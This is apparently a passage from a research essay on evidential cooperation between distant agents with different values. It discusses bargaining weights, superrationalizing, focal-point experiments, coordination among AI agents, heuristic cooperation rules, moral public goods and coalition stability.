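Suppose Alice and Bob each either follow the Nash solution or work only for themselves. Alice gives up 1.85 by following it and gets 3.15 if Bob follows it too. Following it is therefore worthwhile for her only if their choices are correlated strongly enough that her following it raises the probability that Bob does by at least 59 percentage points. Bob gives up 1.24 and gets 1.92 if Alice follows it, so he needs an increase of at least 65 percentage points.

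Evidential reasoning can therefore support a compromise that traders already expect one another to adopt, but it can't determine which one they should expect. Treutlein points out that a dependency equilibrium requires all players to share the same conditional beliefs. He considers this too restrictive unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation makes those beliefs converge. The inference "if I choose the Nash solution, so will they" needs other support. He suggests that other traders are more likely to find a solution that economists have already found.

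### Superrationalizing

A trader can also be wrong about which procedure she is following. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing" and illustrates it with two imaginary groups of traders.

The Straightforwardists have priorities that most other value systems share. They don't think very hard about the compromise and just look for actions that benefit many value systems at once. If everyone did this, the Straightforwardists would do very well. The Complicatedists have unusual priorities and worry that crude reasoning would leave them out. They take great care that no value system loses from the compromise, and spend much of their effort on Supercomplicatedism, which has few supporters and whose priorities are very hard to work out. They expect others to take the same care over Complicatedism.

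Both groups are mistaken. Straightforwardists are tempted to reason crudely because it suits them, while Complicatedists are careful because they feel at risk. Neither group shares the other's motive. If the two groups share any procedure, it is to take as much care as suits their own values, which leads them to do different things.

Alice and Bob could make the same mistake with their weights. Suppose each finds a rule that seems impartial but favours their own side by a factor of 1.2 compared with the Nash solution, and each expects the other to use the same rule. Alice uses a weight of 1.60 and expects a payoff of 12.43, while Bob uses 2.31 and expects 4.62. In fact they get 11.05 and 3.91. Both still gain, but if the factor had been 1.5, Alice would not have gained.

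Complicatedists can also trust others too much. Suppose they all work on a popular project that does nothing for their own values. They reason that if they serve the common good diligently, other traders will too, and whoever is best placed to help Complicatedists will notice. But if the Complicatedists never check whether they are well placed to help some rare value system, they aren't being diligent in the way they expect of others. Gloor has a similar worry about traders who let dice decide when to study an obscure value system, since anyone who would ignore an inconvenient roll should expect others to do the same.

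Even a hunch can break the correlation. Traders might all gain on average if they committed to a set of weights before learning whose values are easy to benefit. But someone who commits because she has a hunch that she'll end up on the winning side can't expect the same commitment from people without that hunch.

As a safeguard, a trader can restate her rule without mentioning her own values and ask whether she would still choose it in another trader's position. This helps only if she knows why she chose the rule. A Straightforwardist may sincerely believe that she likes crude reasoning because it is quick, even if she really likes it because it favours her values. Gloor hopes that if people genuinely try to find the best rule for everyone, their remaining biases will be as likely to favour any given value system as to harm it. His own example gives a reason to doubt this, because careless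 reasoning predictably favours the Straightforwardists.

### Beliefs that experience cannot correct

Suppose Alice avoids superrationalizing and asks what her choice of procedure would indicate about Bob's. If she knew exactly how he would decide, her choice would give her no further evidence about his. She therefore has to judge, from partial knowledge, where Bob's reasoning would lead him if hers led her to the Nash solution.

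Suppose Alice's rules of thumb suggest that Bob would hold back, so she does too. Bob would have followed the Nash solution if he had expected her to, but he correctly predicts that she won't, so he also holds back. Both lose the gains from trade, yet neither made a prediction that turned out to be false, because Alice was wrong only about what Bob would have done if he had expected her to follow the Nash solution.

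Disagreements about what a choice indicates are harder to settle than most disagreements between careful reasoners. A reasoner may have beliefs about what each of her possible choices would indicate, but she makes only one choice, so she can't check her beliefs about the others. Similarly, she can calculate a digit of pi, but not what else would have been true if that digit had been different. Two reasoners can therefore be equally accurate about everything they can check and still disagree about what their choices indicate. The correlations between choices would then be partly subjective, and distant traders could fail to cooperate however capable they were.

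The folk theorem depends on the same freedom. In the limit, nobody departs from the plan, so nothing contradicts what the players believe a departure would indicate.

A few general methods may be best for predicting all kinds of things. If so, capable reasoners would discover those methods through questions they can check, and use them for questions they can't. Agreement is plausible about near-copies, since almost any sensible method implies that they will act alike. It is less clear that reasoners would agree about traders who differ in many ways. They may continue to disagree about those traders if they keep improving by adding ever more specialised methods rather than by converging on a few general ones.

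Alice could also try to predict Bob by using his rules of thumb instead of her own, but she would still need hers to judge how he would respond if she chose differently.

Another remedy is to experiment. If Alice and Bob met repeatedly, she could occasionally cooperate even when she thought she shouldn't, and discover that he reciprocates. Experimenting could also disrupt cooperation that was already working, for example if she occasionally defected. In ECL, a trader can't experiment this way because she never observes how distant traders respond, even to the choices she actually makes. She can test her judgement only on people nearby, and has to assume that it works equally well for distant traders.

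### What people do when they cannot talk

Economists have studied how people coordinate without communicating. Thomas Schelling, who introduced focal points in 1960, thought people could use them even when they disagree about which outcome is best, as long as they care much more about coordinating than about getting their favourite outcome.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Two players separately chose between options and were paid only if they made the same choice. In one version (described in the *Web Appendix*), the options were Chicago skyscrapers, and each player had to imagine being matched at random with a University of Chicago student. Players often coordinated on the option with the more prominent label when the payoffs were equal, but often failed to coordinate when each option paid a different player slightly more.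 According to Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (2017), a payoff difference of only 2% in games with two options made players coordinate less often than if they had chosen at random.

People can do worse than chance. If each player independently picks her own favourite with probability $p$, they match only when one picks her favourite and the other gives way, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when $p$ is one half and lower for any other value. At $p=0.7$ it is 42%. The players fail because each follows the same procedure of leaning towards the option she prefers, and their preferences are opposed.

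Crawford and colleagues explain their results with level-k reasoning, in which each player assumes that the others think one step less far ahead than she does. On their account, labels only break ties, so they stop mattering as soon as the payoffs differ. Isoni and colleagues consider this too extreme, and cite two games that Faillo and co-authors studied in 2017. In both games, players had to choose the same one of three options, and no label stood out:

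| Payoffs if both choose option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Players who chose option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 9 and 10 | 9 and 8 | 5.6% |
| 10 and 9 | 9 and 10 | 9 and 9 | 69% |

Option 3 stands out in both games because the other two are mirror images of each other. In the upper row, though, option 3 gives one player slightly less, and almost everyone avoids it. Players who chose randomly between options 1 and 2 would match half the time and get 4.75 on average, much less than the 8 or 9 they would each get if both chose option 3. For traders, this suggests that a rule may fail as a focal point if it forgoes even a small gain, although adopting it together would be far better than not coordinating.

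The popularity of 9 and 9 is limited evidence that traders would arrive at the same procedure. Players could see that the amounts were equal because both were sums of money. Traders have no common scale for comparing their values, so an outcome that looks equal under one normalisation looks unequal under another.

Larger stakes don't seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that players coordinated on a salient label more often as the stakes rose when their payoffs were symmetric, but that higher stakes made no difference when payoffs were asymmetric.

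### Players who know only their own values

Labels help more when the task resembles a division of goods. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), players separately claimed valuable objects, and cues such as an object's position linked it to one of the players. These cues helped players coordinate more often even when their interests conflicted, though conflict still reduced coordination.

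The 2017 experiment adapted this design to study players who didn't know each other's payoffs. Each player saw a grid with two discs and two bases, one for each player. They each claimed a disc without communicating. If they claimed different discs, each received what her disc was worth to her. If they claimed the same one, neither received anything. In some games each base had a different disc closer to it, and in others both discs were equally far from the two bases.

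Players knew either all the payoffs, only their own, or none exactly. Those who knew only their own are the most like traders. Suppose one disc is worth £10 and the other £11 to each player, neither knows which disc the other prefers, and they are equally likely to prefer the same disc or different ones. If each takes the disc she prefers, they will clash half the time and get £5.50 each on average. If each takes the disc closer to her, they will never clash and will get £10.50 each on average. A player's private information does not help her coordinate, so she should ignore it.

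Isoni and colleagues found no support for their expectation that people would coordinate better when they couldn't be sure that their interests conflicted. Players who knew only their own payoffs found it hard to ignore them and, if anything, coordinated less often than players who knew that they both wanted the same disc. When players didn't know any of the exact payoffs, closeness helped more, but they still coordinated less often than players who knew that both discs were worth the same.

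These results should worry traders, who know their own values best and have no common display. But the players lose everything if their choices don't match, while traders with separable utilities lose little if their weights are close. Such traders should also use their private evidence about the facts, but knowing which weights would benefit them could affect their choice of procedure.

Conflict may also change how people reason. Van Elten and Penczynski (2018) found that players used level-k reasoning more often when their interests conflicted and team reasoning more often when their interests coincided. In team reasoning, each player asks what the two of them should do and then does her part, which is closer to what the argument for a shared procedure requires. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, found signs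 of team reasoning in a bargaining task too. Players claimed near discs significantly more often than far ones, and some players didn't take the advantage the layout gave them.

People can also learn a bargaining rule by practice. *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) conditioned different groups to use four bargaining solutions, then observed whether the groups kept to them over a long series of games. Conventions of this kind develop by trial and error, which requires feedback that distant traders lack.

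### Artificial agents that meet for the first time

Software agents that reason alike can still develop incompatible habits. Kundu and colleagues found in 2026 that most of the language models they tested would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent they believed to be identical. But that game has only one cooperative action, so the models didn't have to work out which of many compromises the opponent would choose.

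Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied that harder problem in 2020 with a game of ten levers. Two agents who have never met each pull a lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the nine, since any of them gives the maximum score. Two agents trained separately in this way will match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

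Hu and colleagues therefore trained each agent with a partner for whom they had randomly swapped the equivalent options. An agent trained this way can't rely on an arbitrary choice among the nine levers, so it learns to pull the tenth. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained by this method also scored higher with separately trained partners than agents trained the ordinary way did.

To get agents to agree on an action, the method relies on their designers using the same procedure and recognising the same options as equivalent. Traders with different values would find it harder to agree on which options are equivalent. Everyone can see that nine levers give the same reward, but whether two compromises are equally good depends on how a trader compares one party's gain with another's.

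## Is a simple rule safer than a full calculation?

Human traders can't carry out Gloor's idealised procedure, so they need something simpler. A simple rule has fewer inputs to get wrong, so the answers of traders who follow it will vary less. But if the rule leaves something out, everyone who follows it makes the same error. Simple rules therefore tend to replace dispersion with bias. Bias wastes less than dispersion, but it moves gains from some parties to others.

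| Rule | What a trader must estimate | What traders give up | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with the values nearby | Local shares and her own comparative advantage | Help for values that nobody nearby holds | Values that are rare everywhere or hard to help |
| Fund what many value systems want | Roughly how many similar traders want it, and how much | Trades between values with nothing in common | Traders who want none of the popular goods |
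| Help when the benefit is large and the cost small | Rough benefits and costs | Many modest trades | Values that others can help only modestly |
| Leave the calculation to successors | Whether successors will know more and still cooperate | Whatever can't wait | Values with urgent needs, or that successors drop |

### Starting from the values nearby

In CLR's post on cooperation heuristics, Gloor sketches a procedure for people on Earth. Its main steps are:

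1. List the value systems that people on Earth hold. Weight each by how many of its supporters take ECL seriously, and by their influence.
2. Even out the shares where they reflect accidents of history, such as who founded a movement. Surveys of moral intuitions can help with this.
3. Find out what would benefit each value system, for example by asking its supporters. Study an unfamiliar one only with some probability, which depends on how common it is.
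4. Adjust plans so that they harm other value systems less or help them more, and give extra weight to those that lose most from the adjustments.
5. Do whatever one is best placed to do, compared with other people interested in ECL.

A trader's neighbours are mainly a source of information. She can compare her skills with theirs, which she can't do with strangers in distant galaxies, and she can ask them what they want. But her trading partners are still the distant agents who reason as she does.

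For the fourth step, Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control could each move the same amount of funding to a cause they both support. The balance between them would stay the same, and the shared cause would gain.

Randomising lets traders specialise without talking to one another. If 1% of traders hold a value system and every trader spends 1% of her time on it, nobody learns much about it. If each trader instead has a 1% chance of specialising in it, the total time spent is about the same, but the few who study it become good at helping it. This works only if the traders who are selected do the work.

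Gloor warns that some value systems can predictably lose from a shortcut even if every action adds to the compromise objective. Suppose ten traders have different values, all with equal weight. Each trader who works on a popular project produces 1 for each of nine value systems and nothing for the tenth. One trader could instead produce 15 for the tenth. If she does, and the others work on the project, the nine get 9 each and the tenth gets 15, a total of 96. If she joins the project without checking her other options, the nine get 10 each, a total of 90, and the tenth gets nothing even though the trader who holds it worked on the project too.

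Gloor isn't sure that his own procedure avoids this problem, since many of its steps depend on intuitive judgements.

### How many value systems to include

Adding value systems to the compromise brings in more potential helpers, but Gloor observed that each helper then has less attention for any one trader. If $N$ equally common value systems take part and every trader divides her effort equally, each value system gets $1/N$ of the effort of each of $N$ groups, which adds up to one group's effort whatever $N$ is. In his view, the gains come from shared priorities and from traders doing what they are best placed to do.

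A longer list gives each trader more chances to find something she is good at, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the good she can do for each value system is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and she helps the one she can help most. On average, the best of three is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of 300 about 2.9. If studying each value system reduces the good she does by 0.05 standard deviations, her net gain is 0.70 with three, 1.04 with ten, and about -12 with 300. Ten is the best number in this example. If studying didn't reduce the good she does, more would always be better, and Gloor agrees that a reasoner with unlimited computing power should include everyone.

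Gloor therefore advises traders to help mainly the value systems they already know. If they do, this is evidence that distant traders also help the value systems they know. A value system that nobody on Earth has heard of can then get help from traders elsewhere who know it. But this doesn't work for values that are obscure everywhere, or for a planet where everyone has the same values, since its inhabitants know no others to help. He also makes an exception for any value system that offers large gains from trade, because leaving it out would be evidence that others pass up similar opportunities.

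### Goods that many value systems share

A trader who works toward a goal she shares with others still gets something she wants if the trade fails. Gloor tentatively considers such projects less risky than those that serve only other people's values, though traders who work only on shared goals miss some of the largest gains.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that these gains can be enormous. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which only she values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. She values a galaxy of simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and the value of each good to her is proportional to its quantity. If a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person, each gets 1,000 if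 everyone chooses simulations and 1,000,000 if everyone chooses the shared good.

Ordinarily, each person would prefer that the others fund the shared good while she keeps her simulations. In ECL, choosing simulations is evidence that similar agents do so too, which removes the advantage of free-riding. She should fund the shared good if

$$\frac{\text{correlated agents who value the shared good}}{\text{correlated agents who value her private good}}>\frac{\text{value she puts on the private good}}{\text{value she puts on the shared good}}.$$

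Each agent counts in proportion to their correlation with her. If 1,000 near-copies share her private values and 100 million others want the shared good but correlate with her at only 1%, the ratio on the left is about 1,000. The article gives no agreed figure for the actual ratio because its contributors disagree about how closely people's private values correlate with the way they make decisions.

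The exact weights matter little in the example. With equal weights, a galaxy of the shared good adds 1,000,000 to the compromise objective, while a galaxy of simulations adds 1,000. The simulations would add more only if their owner's weight were more than a thousand times the average. When values are linear, trades without a shared good produce much smaller gains. Two traders could at best double what they have, and a hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal by the standards of 100 different value systems.

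The argument fails if people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods regardless of how much those goods achieve. Forethought notes that people today rarely give much more to charity after learning that some charities are very effective. Traders also can't use this approach if they have no values in common. Oesterheld points out that someone who cares only about idiosyncratic goals loses when resources shift to shared ones. A shared good may also be worthless or harmful to a minority, for example if most people want to punish wrongdoers excessively.

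Weights and numbers of supporters matter again when there are several shared goods. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values her private good at 1, her nation's benefit at 0.01 and a universal good at 0.0001. One billion people share her nationalism, and ten billion want the universal good. If each group funds its own good, the national good is worth 10 million to her and the universal good 1 million, so she prefers to cooperate with the smaller group. If all the nationalists do the same, everyone else gets a tenth less of the universal good.

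### Helping only when the benefit is large

A more cautious trader can choose to help others only when doing so does a lot of good and barely sets back her own values. Gloor thinks such a rule is unlikely to go wrong but produces far less than the maximum gains. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* proposes a rule without this safety margin, under which a trader helps others whenever she can do so more efficiently than she can promote her own values.

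A trader who helps only when the benefit is well above her own loss often misses little of the possible gain. Suppose she loses 1 unit of value each time she helps, and the benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units. If she helps only when the benefit is at least 3, she misses only about 5% of the net gains from helping whenever the benefit exceeds 1. A high threshold also protects her against optimistic guesses, since the benefits that look largest are often overestimates.

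But if the benefits to a value system never exceed 3, the same threshold rules out almost all help for it. Its supporters still help others but get almost nothing in return.

A safety margin could leave Alice worse off than not trading. Suppose 1.92 units of her utility count as much as one unit of Bob's, as in the Nash solution, and both traders apply a safety margin by helping only when the benefit is at least twice the cost. Alice then produces 0.96 for Bob. Bob never helps her, because even his best opportunity would give her only about 1.65 times what he gives up. Alice ends up with 9.54, less than the 10 she gets without trade, and Bob gets 4.12. The safety margin has the same effect as each trader giving the other's utility half its proper weight.

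Oesterheld suggests that traders give extra attention to value systems that traders can rarely help, whenever they get the chance. This would reduce the bias, but traders would need to estimate how often others can help each value system, which they could ignore under the simple rule.

### Leaving the calculation to successors

Oesterheld recommends ensuring that our descendants cooperate with distant traders, since they will be better than we are at finding out how to benefit those traders. Persuading other people to cooperate can also be worthwhile. A trader who persuades two people to act in her place doubles what she would have achieved by acting herself.

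Waiting is attractive if our successors will know much more about others' values. For example, if our estimates of those values correlate at 0.3 with the truth and our successors' estimates will correlate at 0.9, the same resources will achieve three times as much later. In that case, waiting is worthwhile if there is more than a one-third chance that our successors will have the resources and use them to cooperate.

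In the meantime, traders have to keep those resources available. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale resource extraction and settlement in space, and restricting early resource grabs, because the first allocation could last a very long time.

Oesterheld expects many civilisations to hand power to AI systems eventually, and compares two ways of preparing them. People could build a list of distant traders' values into an AI, or they could build an AI that reasons well about decisions and let it work out the compromise. He thinks the second approach protects against mistakes, because the AI could stop cooperating if it found that ECL doesn't work or that no other traders exist. An AI with a fixed list would keep serving those values even if it gained nothing in return.

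The successors' original values still matter under delegation. If $m$ equally powerful civilisations compromise, each civilisation's values make up $1/m$ of the objective in all $m$ places, so in total they count for as much as if each civilisation served only itself. If our successors drop one of our values, that value loses the weight we contributed.

Successors may also withdraw from a compromise if they calculate that they would lose from it. Oesterheld therefore wants traders to commit before researching who gains. Even if the commitment holds, delay does not help people who are suffering now.

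### When some traders do better without the rest

All four rules leave room for disagreement about who belongs in the compromise, and a split can leave everyone worse off. In Forethought's first example, a shared good is better than private simulations only if more than 1,000 people fund it. If the million people split into 2,000 groups of 500, each with its own idea of the shared good, each person gets 500, half of what she would have had from a private simulation.

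Traders may also have good reasons to split. In Treutlein's Example 64, three players choose among the following contributions, or mixtures of them. Each entry lists what the action produces for players 1, 2 and 3.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

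Without trade, everyone chooses A and gets 3. In the Nash solution, players 1 and 2 put one third on B and two thirds on C, while player 3 stays with A. Players 1 and 2 then get 4.33 each, and player 3 gets 5.67, the largest gain, although he contributes nothing to the others. If players 1 and 2 ignore him and both choose B, they get 5 each and he gets 3.

Player 3 can't get back into the compromise by offering the others a trade. If he puts a small share $s$ of his choice on B, he loses $3s$ and each of the others gains $0.5s$. To make up his loss, players 1 and 2 would each have to move $0.75s$ from B to C. Each of them would lose $0.75s$ by doing so, which is $0.25s$ more than they gain from him.

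If only player 1 leaves player 3 out and player 2 still follows the Nash solution, the payoffs are (4.67, 4.67, 4.33). Everyone still gains. The outcome is also efficient, because B and C tie for players 1 and 2 at the Nash weights.

Oesterheld's warning that traders who exclude others should expect the same treatment is persuasive if a trader doesn't yet know her position. If she is equally likely to be any of the three players, she expects 4.78 from the Nash solution and 4.33 if players 1 and 2 leave player 3 out. But once she knows that she is player 1, she does better in the smaller group. Oesterheld also asks whether traders might form clusters with those whose decisions correlate most strongly with their own.

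A division of the gains is stable if no group can secure more for all its members by leaving. For example, the payoffs (5, 5, 3) are stable. A stable division always exists if utilities are additively separable (Treutlein, Theorem 65). The theorem assumes that a group that leaves prepares for the worst the outsiders might do, excluding threats.

The proof relies on averaging. Suppose any two of three traders could secure 5 each by leaving together. Each trader belongs to two possible pairs and would make a certain contribution in each. If all three stay together and each makes the average of her two contributions, everyone gets at least 5. The traders can make these average contributions by mixing their actions, and the payoffs average too because utilities are separable. Treutlein extends this argument to any overlapping groups by weighting them so that the weights of each trader's groups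 add up to 1. A theorem Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 then guarantees a stable division.

Averaging doesn't help when three people divide a dollar by majority vote, because the effect of one vote depends on the others. Any two can outvote the third and take 50 cents each, but the three can't all get 50 cents, so some pair can always do better by changing the division.

A stable division exists, but separate traders may not find the same one. For Alice and Bob, every shared $L$ between about 1.58 and 2.24 is stable, and Treutlein leaves open how traders should choose among stable divisions.

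They may also disagree about what happens to people outside a group. In his Example 66, the payoffs without trade are (5, 5, 15), because player 3 benefits from what the others do for themselves. Players 1 and 2 could instead pursue a goal they share and get 8 each, leaving player 3 with 5. A compromise that pays (6, 6, 17) would be better for everyone than no trade, but players 1 and 2 would leave it to get their 8. No feasible outcome gives them 8 each and player 3 his 15. No division is stable if player 3 insists on at least 15, but (8, 8, 5) is stable if he accepts that the others may cooperate without him.

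Checking every possible group also quickly becomes impossible as the number of value systems grows. Ten value systems can form 1,023 groups, and 300 can form about $2\times10^{90}$. Traders can avoid most of this work by including only a few value systems, but if their lists differ, they may settle on different divisions even if each checks every group that can be formed from her own list.
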